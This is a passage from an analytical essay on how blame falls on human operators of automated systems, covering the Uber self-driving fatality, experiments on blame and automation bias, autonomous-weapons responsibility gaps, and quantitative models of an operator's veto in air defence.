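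In one place, Elish stretches the idea beyond operators. Google attributed almost all the accidents in its early tests of self-driving cars to human drivers, usually people in other vehicles. Slate reports that ten of the first 12 accidents were rear-end collisions. Elish suggests that the cars may have driven so cautiously that the drivers behind misjudged them and then took the blame for a failure of shared control. This is a doubtful use of the term, since a driver who runs into the car in front has full control of his own car.

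### The Uber safety driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The first headlines were about the car. Within days, television stations were repeating footage of Vasquez looking into her lap until just before the impact, and reporters began to treat her as the cause. Tempe's police chief told one reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against Vasquez.

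Two months after the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car was a modified Volvo whose own safety features, including automatic braking, did not work while Uber's system was driving.

When Elish's article appeared, prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge Vasquez. Shepardson (2023), in *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, reports that prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020 and that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The original charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. Uber faced no criminal charges and resumed testing on public roads nine months after the death.

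This outcome largely fits Elish's prediction. Vasquez, the person in the car, was convicted of a crime, while Uber, which wrote the software and ran the car without the Volvo's automatic braking, was not. But Riess and Sottile report in *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment* that the safety board found she was watching television on her phone, although she maintained that she was monitoring the car's dashboard. According to Motor Authority, the board concluded that her failure to watch the road was the main cause of the crash. If the board was right, she did not simply run out of time but neglected the one task that was hers, and she deserved a good deal of blame. In that case, the best evidence for a moral crumple zone is the contrast between her treatment and Uber's, not the conviction itself.

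The case also casts some doubt on the importance Elish gives to the immediate aftermath. The earliest reports focused on the machine, and attention moved to Vasquez after the video came out. People may find it easier to blame an operator than software when a video shows her mistake but not the software's.

### How people divide blame in experiments

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues tested whether people blame the human more even when the human and the machine make the same mistake. Participants read about invented crashes in which a primary driver drove the car and a secondary driver watched and could override. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the "missed intervention" cases, the primary driver kept the car on course towards a pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve, so both were at fault.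 When a machine drives and a human watches, the arrangement is much like management by exception.

In all five studies, participants blamed human drivers more than machines in these cases. The first three studies combined ratings of blame with ratings of how much each driver had caused the death.

| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the human, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
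| 1 | 786 | A crash that either driver could have prevented | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same kind of crash, with other types of car for comparison | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A realistic newspaper article about a crash | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | A newspaper article, shown to a nationally representative US sample | 2.6 |

The studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. The largest and most representative study found a difference of less than three points, statistically reliable (*p* = .003) but small. A bias of that size in the machine's favour would seldom change a jury's verdict.

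Machines were clearly blamed less when their partner was human. In the first study, machines averaged 68 points of blame when both drivers were machines. A machine that was driving got 57.2 if its backup was human, and a machine that was the backup got 53.4 if the driver was human. The machine's behaviour in the story was the same each time. This supports the part of Elish's comparison in which the human protects the technology. It is weaker evidence that the human absorbs the blame the machine is spared. Awad and colleagues attribute the difference to a fall in the machine's blame and do not show that the human's rose, so some of the blame may have disappeared.

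The "bad intervention" cases go against the idea of a moral crumple zone. In these cases, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the driver who made the mistake more than the other driver, by 64 points in the first study and 58 in the second, and whether the mistaken driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. People do not seem to blame the human automatically. They blame a machine that overrules a human who was right, and they blame it less when the human could have prevented the harm and did not. An operator who fails to use a veto is in the second situation.

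The participants knew the crashes were invented, and Awad and colleagues warn that emotional details, opinion pieces and community leaders also influence how people react to real crashes. They expect similar patterns among military personnel but did not test any personnel.

In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz asked people about a military decision. In their story, commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but the blast would endanger a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then decides whether to launch the missile or cancel the strike. Each participant read about only one of these decision makers. The first study recruited 720 people. Malle and colleagues excluded participants who rejected the idea that a machine could be a moral decision maker, who made up 29 per cent of those who read about the AI and 51 per cent of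 those who read about the drone.

The remaining participants blamed the human pilot more than the machines for cancelling and somewhat less for launching. After Malle and colleagues adjusted for the overall preference between the two decisions, the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines got 7.2 points less. A second study, with 549 participants, found the same pattern for the AI, at 9.6 points. About 80 per cent of people thought the strike should go ahead whether a human or a machine was deciding, so they did not expect different things of the two. Malle and colleagues think participants saw the pilot as part of a chain of command, which excused him for carrying out an approved strike and made stopping one harder to justify.

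A pilot who gets less blame than a machine for launching does not look much like a moral crumple zone. But the study does not directly test the idea, because no human and machine shared control and nobody had misidentified the target. Malle and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people blamed robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions. Wording can also affect blame, as in Petersen and Almor's experiment with "Dr. AI". These findings are a reason not to treat the extra blame on humans in the driving studies as a general rule.

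The results on cancelling may matter more to an operator with a veto. If people blame her more for stopping an approved shot than for letting it go ahead, fear of blame could make her less willing to use the veto. In their third study, Malle and colleagues told some participants that the pilot had checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. The extra blame for cancelling fell from over 20 points to 8.5, although the change was not quite statistically significant (*p* = .07).

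## The argument that the operator is there to take the blame

A moral buffer lowers the responsibility an operator feels, while a moral crumple zone raises the responsibility other people assign to her. Both can apply to the same person, since an inquiry can heavily blame an operator for a shot she felt very little responsibility for. Either can also occur alone, as with three invented operators who each approve a shot at a friendly aircraft.

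| Operator | Control over the shot | Responsibility she feels | Responsibility others assign to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ten seconds and no sign of the mistake, and leaves the checking to the computer | Very little | Low | High |
| Has five minutes and a friendly radio reply on her screen, but leaves the checking to the computer | A good deal | Low | High |
| Has ten seconds and no sign of the mistake, but sees the decision as her own | Very little | High | High |

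The operator who has ten seconds and relies on the computer has a moral buffer and is also in a moral crumple zone. The operator with five minutes may have a moral buffer, but she is not in a crumple zone, because she deserves most of the blame. The operator who sees the decision as her own has no buffer, but she is in a crumple zone because she gets far more blame than her control justifies.

A crumple zone could also weaken a buffer, because an operator who expects to take the blame may feel more responsible.

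### The four premises

Critics go a step further when they claim that armies keep an operator at the console mainly to take the blame. Their argument has four premises, and the last is also its conclusion:

1. In the time available, the operator cannot form an independent judgement of the target.
2. Her approval, or her failure to use a veto, makes her formally responsible for the engagement.
3. When the shot is wrong, people do in fact blame her.
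4. Taking the blame is therefore the main function of her role.

Experiments can test the claim about time, the law of war bears on the claim about formal responsibility, and the record of past shoot-downs shows who took the blame. Even if all three claims are true, it does not follow that the operator is there to take the blame. Football clubs regularly blame managers for defeats they could not have prevented, but hire them for other reasons. The argument also depends on the operator doing nothing else as important as taking the blame. She may pass on warnings from headquarters or notice that the radar is malfunctioning, and neither task depends on judging one target in ten seconds.

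### Three meanings of "function"

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "function" can mean what the designers intended, what the role does in practice, or why the role persists.

To show intention, critics would need a memo, a contract requirement or testimony that somebody put a person at the console to have someone to blame. Elish's definition allows for intention, but she offers no such document for her cases. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) describe operators as "unintentionally, set up to fail". Filler attributes gaps in accountability to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Negligence is easier to prove than a plan because it requires only evidence that officials had good reason to expect the problem and did nothing.

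If "function" means effect, the designers' motives are irrelevant. Critics would have to show who took the blame for wrong shots and compare this with everything else operators achieve. If operators took the blame for four wrong shots but stopped forty others, the main effect of the role would be to prevent mistakes. This comparison is difficult because a wrong shot causes a public scandal, while a shot an operator stops may be recorded only in a log.

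A role can also survive because of an effect that nobody planned, but a useful effect isn't always the reason a role survives. Doctors find the sound of a heart useful, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Critics would therefore have to show that someone with power over the operator's role keeps it because they benefit when she takes the blame. It would be good evidence if an army had rejected a safer arrangement because it would have exposed commanders or a manufacturer to blame.

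Some evidence counts against this argument. Bode and Watts report that after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy began a seven-year research project that led to changes in the operators' displays. A navy that wanted only someone to blame would have had little reason to improve those displays. But the research doesn't rule out a mixed motive, because an institution can try to prevent accidents and still find it convenient that operators take the blame for those that happen anyway.

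The claim about effect is the easiest of the three to support, but also the weakest. "The operator is there to take the blame" suggests a purpose, or at least a reason why the role exists, and examples of operators being blamed cannot establish either.

### Responsibility gaps, scapegoats and rubber stamps

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, and Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes the best-known argument that weapons can create one. In one of his examples, an autonomous robot attacks enemy soldiers who are clearly surrendering. Its programmers designed it to make its own choices, so it would be unfair to blame them for a choice they could not predict. The officer who sent it into battle did not control the choice either. Punishing the robot would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such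 a weapon.

Such a gap may lead to a moral crumple zone, because people want someone to answer for the harm even when nobody deserves the blame. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes Sparrow's warning that officers could end up "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post predicts the same for the soldier in the field, who comes last in the chain.

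However, an operator can be a moral crumple zone even when there is no accountability gap. If a commander carelessly put a battery into automatic mode near a busy air corridor, he deserves blame for the wrong shot, and blaming the operator hides that. *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, similarly treats misplaced responsibility as a separate danger from an accountability gap. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, thinks the military chain of command can solve Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks. If he is right, the gap mostly disappears, but an inquiry could still blame the wrong person.

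Sparrow's argument also applies to fewer weapons than the title of his paper suggests. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, note that he means a machine that can choose its own goals but cannot feel pain. They exclude from the argument all the remote and semi-autonomous weapons of their time, since people remained responsible for programming or activating them. A Patriot battery does not choose its own goals, so a wrong shot by one does not create Sparrow's responsibility gap. Sometimes the programmers, the commander and the operator may all have acted reasonably and nobody deserves blame, but the same is true of many accidents with ordinary machines.

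Scapegoating means deliberately singling somebody out to take the blame. People can choose a scapegoat after the event, and she may have had nothing to do with it. An operator's position at the console, by contrast, marks her out before anything goes wrong, and she may take the blame without anyone having chosen her to.

A rubber stamp is a person who approves proposals without judging them. The term describes what the operator does before the shot, whether or not she is blamed afterwards. An operator who approves every shot without looking may never get into trouble if the computer is always right, and a careful operator can still be blamed for a mistake she had no way of finding. According to the Jerusalem Post piece, a soldier who approves each strike by five drones is in control, but the role is "more symbolic than real" if there are 50 or 100.

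Some writers object to rubber stamps for reasons other than concern for the operator. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that human control is sometimes an illusion that distracts from better ways to make weapons safe, and that a person in the loop can make some systems work worse. Its examples include ships' self-defence systems, which must react faster than people can.

### "Meaningless" control in air defence

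Bode and Watts made the most detailed attempt to apply this kind of criticism to air defence. They catalogued the automated functions of 28 systems and examined four that had shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. Their standard is meaningful human control, which requires that people keep enough knowledge, time and power to be answerable for a weapon's use. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013.

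Bode and Watts argue that human control over air defence systems has become "meaningless" in two senses. Operators cannot deliberate, because the systems work so fast, perform such complex tasks and demand so much of them. Control has also come to mean less over the decades, as designers automated one task after another and left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". At least 89 armed forces use these systems, and Bode and Watts think that their use has set an unspoken standard for how small the human role in a decision to fire may be.

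On their account, an operator has meaningful control over a particular shot only if she understands how the system selects targets, where it tends to go wrong, and the situation around her. She must also be able to question the computer's choice instead of just trusting it. They add that she should be able to abort the attack. An operator with a nominal veto may be able to abort but meet none of the other conditions.

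Bode and Watts suggest that these disasters are so often blamed on "human error" because people find it more appropriate to blame an imperfect person than to examine the automation. Operators at the bottom of the chain of command may then bear the responsibility for failures in how others designed and ran the system. This is close to Elish's view. But Bode and Watts want international law to guarantee their conditions for control, which would make little sense if the operator could do nothing except take the blame.

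The four case studies cannot show how often operators fail, because each was chosen for its disastrous ending. Even if crews stopped nine wrong shots for every one they let through, these case studies would look the same. The catalogue of 28 systems does not show how often operators fail either, because it describes the equipment and not what crews did with it.

### Schwarz on moral agency

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people can have morally meaningful control over weapons that rely on artificial intelligence, even if a person makes the final decision. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she bases her argument on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who ask what it takes for someone to have "guidance control" of an action. As Schwarz summarizes their work, people have this control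 only if they see themselves as moral agents, know enough to foresee the likely results, and decide for themselves, without duress or undue influence.

Schwarz argues that these weapons make each condition harder to meet. People working with computers tend to use quick, automatic reasoning, which makes automation bias more likely. They also know little about how the machine reached its answer. An operator who gets a questionable order usually knows something about her commander's background and prejudices, which helps her decide whether to challenge him. She has no comparable knowledge of a system that learned from data she has never seen. The system's speed leaves her too little time to make up for this, and a recommendation on a screen encourages her to act rather than deliberate.

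Schwarz concludes that it becomes harder for people to take responsibility for a decision and feel its weight. Her argument supports both the premise about time and the idea of a moral buffer. It also makes the blame look less fair, because a person who cannot meet the conditions for moral agency does not fully deserve blame for the result.

Schwarz's case is strongest for weapons that use machine learning, such as the American targeting programmes she discusses. The Patriot batteries of 2003 classified tracks by characteristics such as flight profile and point of origin, which instructors could have explained to the crews, so an operator's ignorance there was partly a failure of training and not an unavoidable feature of the technology. Her argument may also apply too widely. Soldiers with rifles often have to act within seconds and on poor information, and most people partly excuse them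 without concluding that they were not moral agents.

### Four thought experiments

Suppose an army gives its operators a veto button but secretly leaves it disconnected. One operator sees a friendly radio reply, presses the button in time, and watches the battery fire anyway. She judged the target correctly but had no control, so she deserves no blame. Another operator never looks at her screen, and her battery also shoots down a friendly aircraft, killing the pilot. She could not have prevented the death, but she thought she could, so she deserves blame for neglecting her duty, though not for the death. The first operator meets the conditions that Schwarz takes from Fischer and Ravizza. Those conditions can only be a minimum, because they cover what an operator knows and how she decides, but not whether her button works.

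The disconnected button would direct blame towards the operator as well as a working one, as long as nobody found out. An army that only wanted someone to blame would have no reason to repair it. Most armies would presumably repair it at once, which suggests that they also want the veto for something else. This is only modest evidence, because connecting a button is much easier than giving the operator the time and information to use it.

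Suppose an operator has a working button, enough time and good information, and has approved all 1,000 of the shots her computer has proposed. Her record does not prove that she approves shots without checking them. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, and she would catch half of the wrong ones and never refuse a right one, the probability that she would approve all 1,000 is (1 − 0.0005)<sup>1000</sup>, or about 61 per cent. An operator who never looked at the screen would have the same record. An instructor could tell the two apart only by putting wrong labels into a drill and counting the refusals. If one of the real shots turns out to be wrong, how much blame she deserves depends on whether she looked and what she could have seen, not on how often she had approved shots before.

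A third operator decides by tossing a coin. Of 100 proposed shots, 10 are at friendly aircraft and 90 are at real threats. On average, she stops five of the shots at friendly aircraft and 45 of the shots at real threats. She has control, since her veto works and saves lives, but she exercises no judgement. If she had time to look at the evidence, she deserves blame for every mistake she made by relying on the coin, including the missiles she let through.

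The coin helps make the premise about time more precise. Let *w* be the probability that an operator refuses a wrong shot and *r* the probability that she refuses a right one. For the coin-tosser, both are 0.5, and for an operator who approves everything, both are 0. An operator who judges the target has a higher *w* than *r*, and her judgement is independent if the difference comes from something other than the computer's label or score. Judgement is a matter of degree. An operator with a *w* of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.05 is far from reliable, but she would save three in ten of the friendly aircraft wrongly targeted while letting through one in twenty real threats. If critics mean that operators have no judgement at all, they have to show that *w* and *r* are about equal.

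Champagne and Tonkens have actually proposed the arrangement in the last thought experiment. They suggest that a senior figure, such as a general or a president, could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. They call this "blank check" responsibility and make it a condition of holding the office. The office holder must know that the weapon may act unpredictably and agree freely. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is. She would also receive the praise if the weapon did well. Champagne and Tonkens compare her to a ship's captain, who answers for what the crew does even without having caused it.

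Champagne and Tonkens accept that this arrangement partly resembles scapegoating, because the officer takes the blame for an act she did not cause. They argue that her consent makes it fair, and describe it as "vouching for" a weapon rather than singling somebody out for blame. They do not endorse autonomous weapons, and they expect the prospect of punishment to make commanders more cautious about using them.

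The proposal shows that a person can be liable without any control over the particular shot. It is less clear that consent can also make that person deserve blame. A person who agrees to go to prison for her brother's crime does not become guilty of it. Champagne and Tonkens reply that moral responsibility need not depend on having caused the act. Blaming their officer is also easier to justify than blaming the sister, because the officer decides whether anyone uses the weapon and may deserve blame for deciding badly.

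An operator at a console usually lacks the officer's power and freedom to choose. The operator did not decide to deploy the system, and a junior soldier who accepts a posting under orders has not freely agreed to take the blame for the system's mistakes. Champagne and Tonkens would let front-line soldiers state formally whether they are willing to share the responsibility. They also note that the US military certifies its equipment as fit for service, which in their view leaves the operator, not the manufacturer, solely responsible. They suggest asking serving commanders whether they would agree in advance to take the blame for whatever an autonomous weapon does, and think the answers might be enough to halt the development of such weapons.

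## What a person can judge in a few seconds

The critics' first premise is that an operator cannot judge a target independently in a few seconds. An independent judgement requires information the machine did not supply, time to compare it with the machine's label, and the skill to interpret a mismatch.

### What independence requires

Suppose the computer classifies a track as a missile because of its speed and angle of descent. An operator who reads the same speed and angle on her screen and agrees has only repeated the computer's reasoning. If the radar measured the speed wrongly, they are both wrong. A radio report that a friendly patrol is returning could expose the mistake, because it doesn't depend on the radar.

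Such a report helps the operator only if it arrives early enough for her to compare it with the track before the interceptor has to launch.

Cummings cites Raja Parasuraman's view that too much automation degrades people's skills and their awareness of the situation. An operator may also learn a machine's mistakes. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and extended the bias to ambiguous images. An operator trained with a biased system could check a track herself and still repeat the system's error.

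### False prompts in a flight simulator

The best-known early experiment on automation bias is Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the design in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds unless they responded.

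Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. On another 6 events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although an accurate instrument on the same screen contradicted it.

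Cummings writes that 39 of the 40 students with the aid made this second kind of mistake at least once. The average student followed about four of the six wrong instructions, and 23 per cent followed all six, so Cummings overstates the result in writing that they almost always followed wrong instructions.

The aid also helped. On the 88 events it handled correctly, students who had it responded correctly to 83 on average, against 72 for those without it. Over all 100 events, they scored 88.7 against 83.7. On Skitka's figures, the unaided students did better only on the events where the aid failed, although the abstract of the 1999 article states simply that they did better. The students knew the aid made mistakes, but they still made errors by following it. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent.

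Professional pilots made the same kind of error in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). They received a false message that an engine was on fire, after the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, yet they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. People's own accounts of how independently they decide are therefore weak evidence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, no participant who received a robot's advice reported following it blindly, but the pilots would presumably have said the same.

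Like an air defence operator, the students had a few seconds and a second job competing for their attention. But they had instruments they knew to be perfect, which no operator has. An operator has to weigh one doubtful source against another, which is harder than the check the students so often failed to make. The students' aid failed on 12 events in 100. If a battery's computer is wrong far less often, its operators get even less practice at catching its errors.

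### A robot's advice on whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played drone operators. They saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, and a symbol on each image marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

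In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants changed their answer in 58 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second. Most of their first answers had been right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed.

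These people may have behaved reasonably. They did not know that the advice was random, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and on average they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answer. It is sensible for someone who has nearly forgotten what he saw to defer to a second observer. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it (66 per cent) than those who changed it (49 per cent). So the experiment shows that unsure people defer to a machine they know little about, but not that people abandon clear evidence.

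Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not design the task to model real military procedures, and they set no time limit on the decision. Still, participants had nothing left to check once the symbol had vanished, much like an operator who hears nothing on the radio and sees only a track on the screen. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously.

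### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn used the task that looks most like air defence. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and compare its wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

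People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after an AI system's advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for the most knowledgeable group depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 people surveyed answered both factual questions about AI correctly. Switching also includes dropping a wrong answer for a right one, so it does not measure automation bias alone.

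Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer, the cadets had an estimated 8 per cent chance of following an AI system's wrong advice, compared with 18 per cent for the comparison group. These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

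This is encouraging for armies, but the cause is uncertain. The cadets had military training and some teaching about AI, but they also took the survey three years after the public did and were better at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit and nothing hidden, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft and the public 52 per cent. The public's score was about what they would have got by guessing, and people who are guessing have no judgement of their own for a machine to override.

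Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. They say they counted only trials in which the AI system contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet trials almost exactly match the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is about 519).

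| Task | Time limit | What people could check | When the machine's answer came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | 10 seconds for a gauge | Instruments that were always right | As the event happened |
| Holbrook and colleagues | None for the decision | Their memory of an image | After their own first answer |
| Horowitz and Kahn; Kahn and colleagues | 10 or 7 seconds for the first answer | The visible parts of the aircraft | After their own first answer |
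| Patriot console | Seconds | Track data, and radio reports if they arrive in time | Before the operator judges the track |

The order in which people get the information could matter a good deal. In the drone and aircraft tasks, participants made an initial choice before they saw the machine's answer, while a Patriot operator sees the machine's label first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see a recommendation to reduce overtrust. If that works, the drone and aircraft experiments may understate the bias at a console, where nobody has time to deliberate first.

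None of these experiments isolates the effect of time. In the aircraft task, the shorter limit seems to have coincided with the more heavily hidden aircraft, so either could explain a change in behaviour. *Split-Second Decisions* offers more direct evidence on time, and in its experiment time pressure did not strengthen the effect of wrong advice. The evidence that people rely too heavily on machines is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that having only a few seconds makes them rely on machines much more is weak. A shortage of time may cause harm in a simpler way, because the operator has to decide before any outside information arrives.

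### How much of the outcome is the operator's

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, of Tel Aviv University, have tried to put a number on the operator's contribution. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define her share of causal responsibility as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y*<sub>1</sub> … *Y*<sub>m</sub>, *Y*<sub>a</sub>, *Y*<sub>s</sub>) / *H*(*Z*)

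*Z* is the action that the person and the machine together end up taking, such as firing or not firing. *Y*<sub>1</sub> to *Y*<sub>m</sub> are the machine's measurements of *m* features of the situation, *Y*<sub>a</sub> is its analysis of them, and *Y*<sub>s</sub> is the action it selects. *H*(*Z*) is the entropy of *Z*, a measure in bits of how uncertain the action is beforehand:

*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*z*)

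Here *p*(*z*) is the probability of each possible action *z*, Σ means adding up over all of them, and the vertical bar in the formula for Resp(*Z*) means "given". The numerator is the average uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows all the machine's measurements, conclusions and choices. Douer and Meyer attribute this remaining uncertainty to the person. Resp(*Z*) ranges from 0, where the machine fully determines the action, to 1, where its output doesn't help predict the action.

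For a weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets, the formula simplifies to *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*), where *Y* is the machine's label. Suppose a computer labels 50 of 100 objects as targets and 50 as harmless, and the operator fires at 45 of the labelled targets and 5 of the other objects. She fires at 50 of the 100 objects, so without the label the outcome is as uncertain as a coin toss, and *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. With the label, an observer could predict her action nine times out of ten. The remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. Her share is 0.47 / 1, or 47 per cent, although she overruled the computer only ten times in a hundred. If she overruled it twice in a hundred, once in each direction, her share would be 14 per cent.

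Douer and Meyer then ask how large the share would be for an ideal operator, who knows exactly how reliable the machine is and always chooses the action with the best expected result. They measure the ability to tell targets from other objects as sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds of object. In their worked example, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent if the machine's sensitivity is more than twice hers, and is close to zero if it is more than three times hers. When the two sensitivities are equal, her share is between 40 and 60 per cent if both are high and between 60 and 80 per cent if both are low.

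The operator in this example always makes the final decision, either by choosing or by acquiescing. Her share is small because she has a poor view of the object and sensibly follows a machine with a better one. It is the same under management by consent and management by exception because she gets the same information in both. The model leaves out time, so a real operator with ten seconds may contribute even less. Douer and Meyer conclude that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and cite moral crumple zones as one possible result.

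The operator's share can also rise without better eyesight. If she weighs a wrong shot against a missed threat very differently from the designers, she will overrule even a much better machine more often. In the paper's example, a large enough difference raises her share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

In the model, the relevant probabilities stay constant, but they might change in a war. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a later demonstration of the model, still describes the work as "an initial step" towards measuring responsibility in real systems.

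### Why a share of the outcome is not a share of the blame

Even an accurate figure for the operator's share of causal responsibility would not show how much blame the operator deserves. Douer and Meyer accept this in principle, since they claim to measure only causal responsibility. But they also hope their measure could help protect operators from unjustified liability, which would require more than the formula.

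The formula measures how unpredictable an operator's decisions are to someone who can see the computer's output, whether the cause is good judgement, carelessness or intoxication. An operator who tosses a coin for every track has a share of 100 per cent, because her decisions don't depend on the computer's label. An operator who checks every track carefully, finds that the computer was right each time and never overrules it has a share of zero.

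The share is also an average over many engagements, while blame usually concerns one. Suppose an operator's share over a year is 5 per cent, and one night she ignores a friendly radio reply and lets the battery shoot down the aircraft that sent it. The 5 per cent does not excuse her. Douer and Meyer discuss another measure, which sets a person's responsibility for a particular outcome at 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the person's own action made the difference. An operator with a working veto already makes the difference, so *N* is 0 and her responsibility is 1. They reject this measure for their purpose because designers need to predict average contributions, not explain one past event. A board of inquiry does have to explain one event, but the figure would also be 1 for an operator who had no sign of the mistake. Whichever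 number it used, the board would still have to ask what she could have known.

In the experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants felt more responsible in conditions where their share of responsibility was larger according to the model. But they did not base that feeling mainly on how much they had actually contributed.

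### What a veto is worth

An operator's small contribution can still be worthwhile, because a few correct vetoes may save lives. Suppose a computer labels 1,000 tracks hostile, but 20 are friendly aircraft. If the operator vetoes 30 per cent of the shots at friendly aircraft and 2 per cent of the shots at real threats, she saves 6 friendly aircraft, fails to save 14, and lets about 20 of the 980 threats through.

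In this invented example, the operator is exercising judgement, since she is 15 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. But only 6 of her 26 or so vetoes are correct. A commander who reviewed them would see that about three in four were wrong, and might tell her to stop interfering.

Whether he should depends on what each error costs. Let *F* be the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft and *T* the cost of letting a threat through. Her vetoes do more good than harm if

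6 × *F* > 19.6 × *T*

or, in other words, if *F* is more than about 3.3 times *T*. If the threats are slow drones that another battery will probably catch, *T* is low and the veto is well worth keeping. If each threat is a ballistic missile aimed at a barracks, *T* may be far higher than *F*, and the same operator with the same skill costs more lives than she saves.

The result also depends on how often the computer is wrong.

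| Friendly aircraft among 1,000 tracks called hostile | Friendly aircraft saved | Threats let through | The veto helps if a wrong shot costs at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 20 | 67 times a missed threat |
| 20 | 6 | 19.6 | 3.3 times a missed threat |
| 100 | 30 | 18 | 0.6 times a missed threat |

A veto is therefore most useful where friendly traffic is heavy or the computer is poor, and a better computer can make the operator's interventions harmful even if her own judgment gets no worse. Halving her false alarms, from 2 per cent of the right shots to 1, would lower the break-even ratio in the example with 20 friendly aircraft to 1.6, as would doubling the number of aircraft she saves.

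The calculation assumes that the operator's skill does not depend on the time she has. Less time would probably bring the two veto rates closer together, but the experiments do not show that they become equal. The cadets usually kept a correct answer when an AI system contradicted it, and even Skitka's students rejected about a third of the false instructions.

### HMS Gloucester and expert intuition

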